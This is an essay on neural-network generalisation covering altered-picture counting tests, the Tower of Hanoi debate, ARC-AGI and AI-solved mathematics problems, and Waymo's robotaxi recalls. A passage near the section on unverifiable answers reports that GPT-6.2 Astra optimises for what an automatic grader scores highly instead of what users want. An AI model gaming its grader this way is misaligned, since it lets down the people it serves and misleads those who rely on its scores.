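Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models that could process both images and text. They used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked the models how many legs each animal had. They also made small changes to logos, flags and game boards, and rejected any unclear pictures.

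The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they were right about the altered animals only 2.1 per cent of the time. Their average across seven kinds of image was 17 per cent. One of the seven raised that average because it used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Without the illusions, the average is about 11 per cent. Three-quarters of all the answers would have been right for the familiar version.

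These pictures are near matches because almost everything in them fits the usual answer. The models' internal representations of the images contained at least some information about the extra legs, since a simple classifier that read only those representations could count the legs correctly 95 per cent of the time. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which made the subjects less recognisable, accuracy across all the tasks rose from 17 to 38 per cent.

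*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary and one altered, and offered four possible answers.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority answer of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

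A majority of 25 people will be right more often than a typical person, so the table exaggerates the gap a little, but the gap is still very large. When the models miscounted altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77 per cent of the time. They overlooked missing parts more than added ones, giving the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with something missing but only 22 to 36 per cent of those with something extra.

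The pictures differ from those of Vo and colleagues, so the rise from 17 to 49.5 per cent doesn't measure progress. For most of the tests, Alzahrani and colleagues also turned off reasoning, the working a model writes out before it answers. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts helped about as much. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 aren't their companies' strongest models, and the strongest may do much better.

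The size of the problem also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 15 per cent of altered pictures in a counting task but 85 per cent of altered industrial pictures.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the models lack the concept of counting legs or have it but answer with the usual number anyway. They put solved examples in the prompt. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they might show the model a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the correct counts. If the model couldn't count legs at all, a few examples would be unlikely to teach it.

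With 16 examples, the largest model Wang and colleagues tested improved by 27 points on altered pictures and by 3 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught it how to format its answers, they should have helped about equally with both. Smaller models gained much less, and on the counting task the large models got slightly worse at ordinary pictures. Vo and colleagues had found that examples didn't help the models of 2025. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues tested newer models, or because they took care to balance the answers in their examples.

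So the larger models often have the ability but don't use it. They often apply the sensible default that dogs have four legs even when a visible fifth leg should override it. The examples correct this only if someone already knows that the pictures may be odd in this way.

### Longer puzzles and new combinations

Researchers at Apple changed the length of a problem instead of its appearance. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short method works for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that has learned the general method should be able to apply it to a taller stack.

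Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not prevent the collapse. Marcus's "knockout blow" essay was about this paper.

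According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models began to go badly wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, or 255 moves. An occasional slip could produce such a collapse by itself. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 77 per cent for eight disks, 36 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for twelve. A model could therefore have the right method and still fail nearly every time on a tall stack. Slips don't explain why the models wrote less working on harder puzzles, though.

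Critics also found faults in the test. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three under the puzzle's rules. Critics also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers didn't fit. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) leaves only about two per move. But the models failed on much shorter puzzles too. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no Tower of Hanoi answer reached the length limit, so length limits were not the main cause.

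The most widely shared reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reported that models did very well when asked for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, points out that an AI wrote this reply, that it started as a joke and that it contained errors. The result is still plausible, but it shows little about abstraction. Programming textbooks have used the puzzle as an exercise for decades, so a model could write the program from memory.

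The puzzles are good evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the general method.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew what the training data contained. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the step in between.

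Models trained on a combination got it right every time. Models trained on every combination except moving the first letter twice got that combination right only 0.01 per cent of the time. Their written working was correct, but their final answers were wrong. Other models were trained to do two operations in one order and then tested on the reverse order. Their answers were all right, because the order doesn't change the result, but their working was wrong. They had evidently kept to the order used in training.

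This resembles Marcus's old experiment with even numbers. The models had seen only three combinations, so their training gave little evidence that any operation can follow any other. They also learned the missing combination quickly once it made up about 0.015 per cent of the data. Commercial language models are trained on far more varied combinations, but Zhao and colleagues report the same general pattern in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

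They also derive a limit on how badly a model can do when the test cases differ from the training cases:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

B is the largest possible error on one case, n is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common. For completely new cases, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. A model could therefore fail on unfamiliar cases without exceeding the limit, but the limit is no reason to expect failure, which depends on what the model has learned.

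In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) surveyed several hundred studies and found that models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed. Irrelevant information, reordering or rewording can also change their answers. Progress on standard tests has not always removed this weakness. GPT-3 mostly failed tests that ask what another person believes. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of these tests, but could still fail when the questions were changed slightly. The survey came out in January 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

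### Games without instructions

The best evidence on the other side comes from tests designed to make memory useless. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs a series of them, including ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to recolour every enclosed shape according to its size. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't give the answer to another.

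ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table shows its ARC-AGI-3 results and those of its predecessor, which come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

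| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to this software.

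At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent with the standard setup and 98.4 per cent with the adapted one, so the software clearly made a large difference. A person would also do worse if they forgot their own reasoning after every move. Going by ARC Prize's description, the software gave the model no information about any game, so the model still had to discover the rules itself.

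GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not just trying every action until something worked. ARC Prize reports that it described each game as a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is much closer to learning an abstraction than anything models did in the altered-picture tests.

### Open problems in mathematics

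The solutions to open problems can't be in a model's training data. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most of the broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these results solve the whole problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

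A new solution can be built from known techniques. The mathematician Roman Sauer described an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his is to replace one kind of geometric space with a related object from another field, and he had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. OpenAI's model used the trick and that paper to solve two of the problems, which Sauer called "so different, they could not be farther apart".

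The model could have read about the trick, but it still had to recognise that the trick applied to two problems that didn't look alike. A learner that relied on surface similarity would be unlikely to do that. Mathematicians make much of their progress by reusing methods this way.

OpenAI's model produced results on roughly 9 per cent of the 4,000 or so problems it worked on. That is a remarkable record in research, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but a car that handled only 9 per cent of strange junctions correctly would be useless.

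### What explains the progress

The models may have learned more general abstractions, or their training may simply cover more cases. A company can generate huge numbers of grid puzzles and simple games, and after enough practice on these, a new ARC task may not be very unfamiliar to a model. This could account for part of the rise from 3 to 95.8 per cent. It would also help explain why models do so well on these tests while other recent models still miscount the legs in pictures of animals, since few people have had a reason to make training pictures of five-legged dogs. Wider coverage explains the mathematics results less well, because there training can supply methods but not the answers.

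The models may also succeed by making many attempts and checking them. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 99 per cent. A proof checker can then pick out a correct one.

Checking must have helped, but it can't replace good ideas. If a model's chance of finding the right approach on each attempt is close to zero, more attempts achieve little. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took about three hours of ordinary computing, far less than a search by thousands of agents would use. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easy to find by trial and error. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones.

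Symbolic tools are the remaining candidate. Proof checkers apply exact rules, as do programs that a model writes and runs. Marcus gives these tools much of the credit. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the games it plays, after he had campaigned for that approach for nearly a decade.

He also cites a Tufts University experiment in which robots had to solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a system that joined a neural network to a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which it had not practised, the combined system succeeded 78 per cent of the time, while the purely neural systems never succeeded.

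These two examples support different claims. Engineers built the symbolic planner into the Tufts system, and Marcus acknowledges that they designed it for this one purpose. He would prefer a general system that could work out what it needs for each occasion. GPT-6 Astra seems to do something like that when it invents a shorthand for a new game. If it learned to do this through training, the result suggests that symbols are useful for reasoning but that engineers may not need to build them in.

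Scott Alexander defended a view of this kind on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, before GPT-4 came out. He suggested that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers work like formal logic. A large enough network might do the same. He also gave a five-year-old questions that Marcus had used to test GPT-3, to show that such failures need not mean a missing faculty. The child got 73 per cent right and GPT-3 got 63 per cent. Alexander thought his theory had about an even chance of being true.

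He also observed that later models correctly answered most of the questions on Marcus's published lists of failures. Marcus replied that he could always find new failures because the models still lacked understanding. Alexander agreed that Marcus would find them and declined to bet otherwise. Both could be right, because a company could fix every published failure by training on it, which would be case-level handling, and leave similar questions unsolved. The ARC and mathematics results are harder to dismiss as case-level handling because the models faced new problems.

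OpenAI has not published enough about how Astra works to show how much each explanation contributes. Still, wider coverage, repeated attempts and outside tools don't easily explain how a model recognises an old trick in an unfamiliar problem or works out the rules of a game it has never seen. The strongest current models can probably carry some abstractions over to new cases, which Marcus's 1998 networks could not do. This ability counts against any claim that neural networks can't do so in principle.

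How far this ability extends is a separate question. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, inferring that the whole has some property because a part does. A model that is excellent at mathematics need not be excellent at everything. Likewise, a model that miscounts legs in the altered pictures may still have good abstractions elsewhere.

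### When nobody can check the answer

Marcus expects, with good reason, that models like Astra will do best where someone can verify the answer. Without a proof checker, a user with 500 attempts at a problem might have to pick one at random, which would bring the chance of success back to 1 per cent.

A slightly unreliable checker isn't much better. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of the 500 attempts, it will accept about 5 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in six will be right. Someone judging business plans or medical advice would probably make more mistakes than that, and might not discover them for years.

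Being able to check answers also matters in training. Shojaee and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly through training that rewards answers a program can verify. A company can train a model this way on millions of mathematics problems, but it has no equally cheap and reliable way to score tact or good judgement. If the company uses a rough substitute for such a score, the model may learn to satisfy the substitute. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an automatic grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He says it solves extremely hard problems yet has great trouble working out what people are asking it to do. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) likewise reports user complaints alongside the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

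A mathematical problem also states all its conditions, so McCarthy's qualification problem doesn't arise: no unstated exception can turn up halfway through a proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, because a proof checker can't do that. The ARC games leave their rules unstated, but the player can try an action and see what happens, whereas a driver can't safely find out whether a raised hand means stop by driving on.

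Tools and extra reasoning help only if the model uses them. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, which should make legs easy to count. The model used them on only 30 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about two points. Questions about familiar animals look easy, and the model usually answered them straight away.

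## What does driverless driving show about fixing cases one at a time?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides the best available test of fixing cases one at a time. Its cars carry passengers in 15 American cities with nobody at the wheel. When the company decides that its software has a safety defect, it has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The filings describe what went wrong and what Waymo changed, and later events show whether the change was enough. Waymo owns the whole fleet and carries out these recalls by installing new software, often before it files the paperwork, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

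### How Waymo prepares for rare events

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move away from the many specialised programs that early driverless cars ran, such as separate ones for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo now uses a few large networks, on the theory that a big enough network with enough data will learn on its own what matters in a scene. It also uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, for scenes that need interpretation, such as a police officer giving hand signals at the site of a collision.

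Waymo does much of its training and testing in simulation. The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording, so the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the simulated car brakes or swerves. In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to the simulated car. If one cuts across three lanes and the simulated car brakes hard, the traffic behind responds, so the software can learn from the consequences of its own choices.

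Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company simulates tens of billions. An event that happens once in a million miles will occur on the road a few times a week, but at the same rate it could occur 10,000 times in 10 billion simulated miles. This works only if the simulator can produce the event, though, and a simulated officer, for example, can do only what the simulator's model of officers allows.

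Another program, the Critic, searches the real and simulated driving for mistakes, from breaking traffic laws to braking uncomfortably. That leaves engineers more time for the hardest cases. A separate safety system in the car checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Waymo therefore uses both of the proposed solutions to outliers, along with written rules. Simulation and the Critic cover more individual cases, the large networks are supposed to learn abstractions, and the final check enforces rules, although it too has learned components. This mix makes it hard to credit or blame any one method for what the cars do. Even a strict rule depends on recognition, because the final check can keep a car out of a closed lane only if some part of the system has detected the closure.

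### What the safety record measures

The company has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. It says that its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure repeated by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A reduction like this is

1 − (Waymo's serious crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' serious crashes per mile).

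The human crash rate is the harder one to get right, because it has to come from similar roads and count crashes of the same severity. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Most of its driverless miles are probably on slower roads, so its record is weaker evidence about freeways.

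Serious crashes are also uncommon, which makes the percentage uncertain. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 over some distance and Waymo had 2. That is a 95 per cent reduction, but a count of 2 is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.2 to 7, so the true reduction could be between 82 and 99 per cent. Even 82 per cent would be a great improvement on human driving.

Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires 275 million miles, so Waymo's 200 million would be too few even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash.

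The 95 per cent figure also leaves out mistakes that don't end in a crash, such as when a car drives past a school bus while children are getting off but hits no one. Waymo's cars may be far safer than human drivers on average and still repeatedly mishandle one kind of situation, just as a good overall score hid the X-ray network's trouble with untreated collapsed lungs.

### Stopped school buses

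American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or nearly stopping for these buses.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new version, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

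Two sensible defaults, "stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't block a bus", conflicted, and Waymo's software wrongly followed the second. Waymo fixed this as Reiter and Criscuolo would have recommended, by ranking the defaults so that staying stopped now takes precedence over getting out of the way.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on while the arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring caught it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

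A week later Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Topka asked about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The email also asked whether there was a software fix and whether Waymo would file a recall for it. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

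By January 2026, cameras on the Austin district's buses had recorded 23 violations, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. One violation, on 12 January, involved an error by a remote assistant. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

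Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that does not show whether they became more or less frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo had replaced it everywhere, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If incidents had continued at a constant weekly rate, about 85 per cent of them would have come after the fix. If 60 per cent did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters, and if 95 per cent did, it more than tripled.

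Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Both Waymo and NHTSA could be right if most of the incidents after the November 2025 update happened in the winter. Either way, the update did not eliminate the problem.

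### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The incident happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then continued at a reduced speed.

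The car detected the flooding but responded wrongly, so more pictures of floods might not have helped. Slowing down is a good default for most uncertain hazards, such as loose gravel or a ball rolling into the street, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. Waymo described the defect as limited to faster roads, so its cars may already have stopped for deep water on slower roads but not at 40 miles per hour.

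On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and in places with a high risk of flooding. This first step did not change how the cars respond to water. When Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA reminded it to submit a description of one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo fixed its cars' behaviour around freeway construction several times in 2026. The first failures were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

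On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where people were working. Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone, or might have given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second possible cause resembles the school-bus fault, since a car can detect that a lane is closed and still enter it if another rule has a higher priority.

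Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Citing the next recall filing, Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

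California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and Paoletto reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. It filed another recall on 19 November, for 4,488 vehicles, but had no permanent remedy. None of the incidents in closed lanes that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

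The Highway 280 incident is the most interesting of these because people can handle the same situation without being trained for it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that the police were carrying out a "traffic break", in which a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while someone removes debris or deals with a crash. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to California and was confused at first, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car anyway. To infer that the officer probably doesn't want to be passed, a driver needs some idea of what police are for, but doesn't need to have seen a traffic break before.

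### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for the same 4,488 vehicles, after a real incident similar to the example of the officer at the green light. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly hid the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

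The car evidently recognised the officer and understood at least some of the signals, which the vision-language models in the 2025 tests could not do reliably. It went wrong when it could no longer see the officer. According to Rivers, Waymo's cars had failed to stay stopped, so the software probably treated the order to stop as lasting only while the officer was visible. People assume that the order still holds when a passing lorry blocks their view of the officer.

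In the school-bus failure, too, the car stopped correctly, then moved off before anyone had released it. Waymo repaired the two failures a year apart, as separate defects. A rule such as "stay stopped until whoever stopped you lets you go" would cover both, as well as Koopman's road worker with a stop sign on a loose pole. The rule would need its own exceptions, such as when an officer gets back in the patrol car and leaves without waving anyone on.

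### Are these situations outliers?

Stopped school buses and construction zones are common on American roads, so they hardly seem to be outliers. Driverless cars have made mistakes with both, but that doesn't make either one an outlier unless we accept Koopman's circular definition of an edge case.

The school-bus failure is best understood as an exception. Waymo described the fault as a conflict between two rules, rather than a shortage of buses in the data. Its cars had the right rule for buses, but a second rule could override it. The conflict appeared when an update to another part of the software changed how often the second rule applied. More recordings of school buses would probably not have fixed that.

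Construction zones are common on freeways, but crews arrange the cones, signs, lorries and lights differently each time, and some arrangements are rare. A network could handle the usual ones and still fail when a gap between two cones happens to be as wide as a lane. An engineer would find plenty of construction zones in the data and might wrongly conclude that the network had enough examples of each kind.

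Flooded high-speed roads are rare, and no company would want to collect many examples of them with real cars. Officers directing traffic are less rare, but the recall concerned an officer who disappeared halfway through, which must happen in only a small fraction of such scenes.

Of these cases, the traffic break comes closest to a completely new situation. But Waymo's cars had been driving on Californian freeways for years, so the company may well have had recordings of traffic breaks. Hogan's experience suggests that it is fairer to compare the cars with newcomers from another state, who seem to handle traffic breaks well enough.

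### Why a patch misses the next case

People who write a patch naturally base its conditions on the failures they have already seen. The software in the June recall, for example, improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition made sense in a repair for cars that had driven into construction zones. In November, a car failed to respond properly to police vehicles during a traffic break, which can happen on any stretch of freeway. If the car was not in a construction zone, the June improvement would not have applied.

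The sequence of freeway failures suggests the same thing. After the first, Waymo worked on cases where its cars had driven past a sign on a ramp into a closure. The next cars entered from an adjacent lane, between cones. A list of planned closures would help with the first kind whatever the signs looked like, but only if it was accurate and included the closure.

A patch can also remove one cause of a failure and leave others. A car might pass a stopped school bus because its software calculates that it is in the bus's way, because a parked van hides the stop arm, or because a remote assistant gives it the wrong answer. A camera on the bus would record the same failure in all three cases. The November 2025 update gave staying stopped a higher priority, which addresses the first cause but doesn't help a car that hasn't detected the arm. Waymo said the update also included other improvements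 around school buses but didn't describe them. NHTSA's new query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can say whether the patch failed or fixed only one of several causes.

Updates can also undo earlier work. The school-bus fault appeared because Waymo changed how it predicts what other road users will do, which presumably helped in most situations. Ripple-down rules avoid this problem, but in a driving system made of a few large networks, almost all behavior depends on the same components, so a change that helps in one situation can cause errors in another. A company can rerun its old test cases after every update, but a test catches the damage only if it includes the conditions that the updated system handles differently. A simulated school bus that never seemed about to pull away might not have triggered the fault.

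None of this proves that the supply of variants is endless. Construction zones may have 50 important variants, of which Waymo has now encountered ten. Or they may have 50,000, in which case Wentworth's point about corners applies and fixing them one at a time will never cover them all. Eleven incidents in six weeks, after two rounds of repair, are some evidence against the optimistic view. It is hard to say how strong that evidence is without knowing how many different faults were involved, since a single fault could have caused all eleven.

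Hogan is fairly relaxed about this and expects engineers to solve such cases as they come, "recall by recall", much as people learn. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a new driver who gets one traffic break wrong, or merely watches one, will usually handle the next, even in a different place with a different number of police cars. Waymo does have one advantage over people, since a lesson learned in Phoenix can reach every car in the fleet within days. A mistake can spread the same way, as one did in September 2025.

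### Teaching the car or keeping it away

Some of Waymo's remedies changed what the car does in the difficult situation, while others stopped it from getting into the situation at all.

| Failure | Change to the car's behaviour | Keeping the car away | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Staying stopped takes priority over clearing the way | Not part of the recall | More violations, and a federal query in November 2026 |
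| Flooded roads | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall | Weather limits and map changes | The cars should meet fewer floods, so there is less to judge by |
| Freeway construction | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speed (June 2026) | Freeway restrictions in April, May and November | Eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Police hand signals | Update completed on 6 November 2026 | Not part of the recall | Too early to tell |

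Keeping the car away from a hazard is quick and can be very effective. Waymo applied its flood restrictions on the day of the incident, and a robotaxi that never uses freeways can't drive into freeway construction. Education Week reports that the Austin and Atlanta school districts sought the same kind of protection by asking Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

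Avoiding trouble spots works only if someone knows in advance where they will be. Forecasts and maps can warn of floods and planned roadworks, and school timetables are public. A traffic break comes without notice, so the only way to avoid one is to stay off freeways altogether, which makes trips slower for riders who would have used them. That may be reasonable for a few months, but a company that responded to every failure this way would gradually run out of roads it could use.

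Keeping the cars off freeways also provides no evidence that they have improved. If Waymo's cars enter no closed freeway lanes in December 2026, that will be because they are not carrying passengers on freeways. The company plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, which should produce some evidence at much lower risk. Meanwhile, its robotaxis will spend more time on city streets, where there are more school buses and officers directing traffic.

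Remedies can also conflict. Hogan asks what happens if the police send traffic on a detour that leads onto a freeway, where the robotaxi isn't allowed to go. The restriction that followed the construction incidents would then conflict with the duty to obey an officer, and somebody would have to decide which takes priority.

### Are failures becoming rarer?

Reported incidents can rise even as the cars get better, because Waymo's fleet is growing quickly. The company reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about four and a half times the present number. If each car encountered the same situations as now, the failure rate per encounter would have to fall by nearly four-fifths to keep incidents from increasing.

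Miles are a poor measure of exposure for this purpose. A million miles at night might include no stopped school buses at all, while a million miles on weekday mornings might include thousands. To tell whether a repair has worked, an outsider would need to know:

- how many times the cars encountered the situation, such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane, before and after each software update;
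- how many times they got it wrong, including cases without a crash or a citation;
- whether the method of finding those mistakes stayed the same;
- where and when they happened, and how many cars failed at the same place.

Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March meets almost none of these conditions. Citations depend on somebody noticing a violation, and although Austin's buses have cameras, a Waymo that passes a bus without one may leave no record except Waymo's own. The period also includes the summer holidays.

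Zero citations would mean little without the number of encounters. Suppose the cars used to drive past one stopped bus in every 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show only that the rate was now probably no worse than the original one in 1,000. Waymo would need about 30,000 such encounters to show a tenfold improvement. A fleet of this size may well have had that many, and if so, publishing the figure would strengthen Waymo's case considerably.

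Failures also come in clusters. Seven cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, five made a similar mistake in Phoenix on another, and three entered the same closure near Burlingame. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but cars running the same software are likely to respond alike to the same cones. A statistical test that treated the seven Bay Area failures as independent would overstate the evidence they provide. For many purposes they are closer to one failure, and the useful number is how many different construction zones the cars handled properly.

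Expansion also makes the overall failure rate misleading. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep running into unexpected situations as the company adds cities. Suppose the failure rate in the old cities falls from 10 to 8 per 10,000 encounters, while the new cities, with a quarter of all encounters, have a rate of 20. The overall rate then rises from 10 to 11, even though the software has improved in the old cities, the only ones with an earlier rate to compare. Adding cities with dry weather and wide streets can instead lower the overall rate even if the software has become worse in the old ones. Separate figures for each city would avoid both mistakes.

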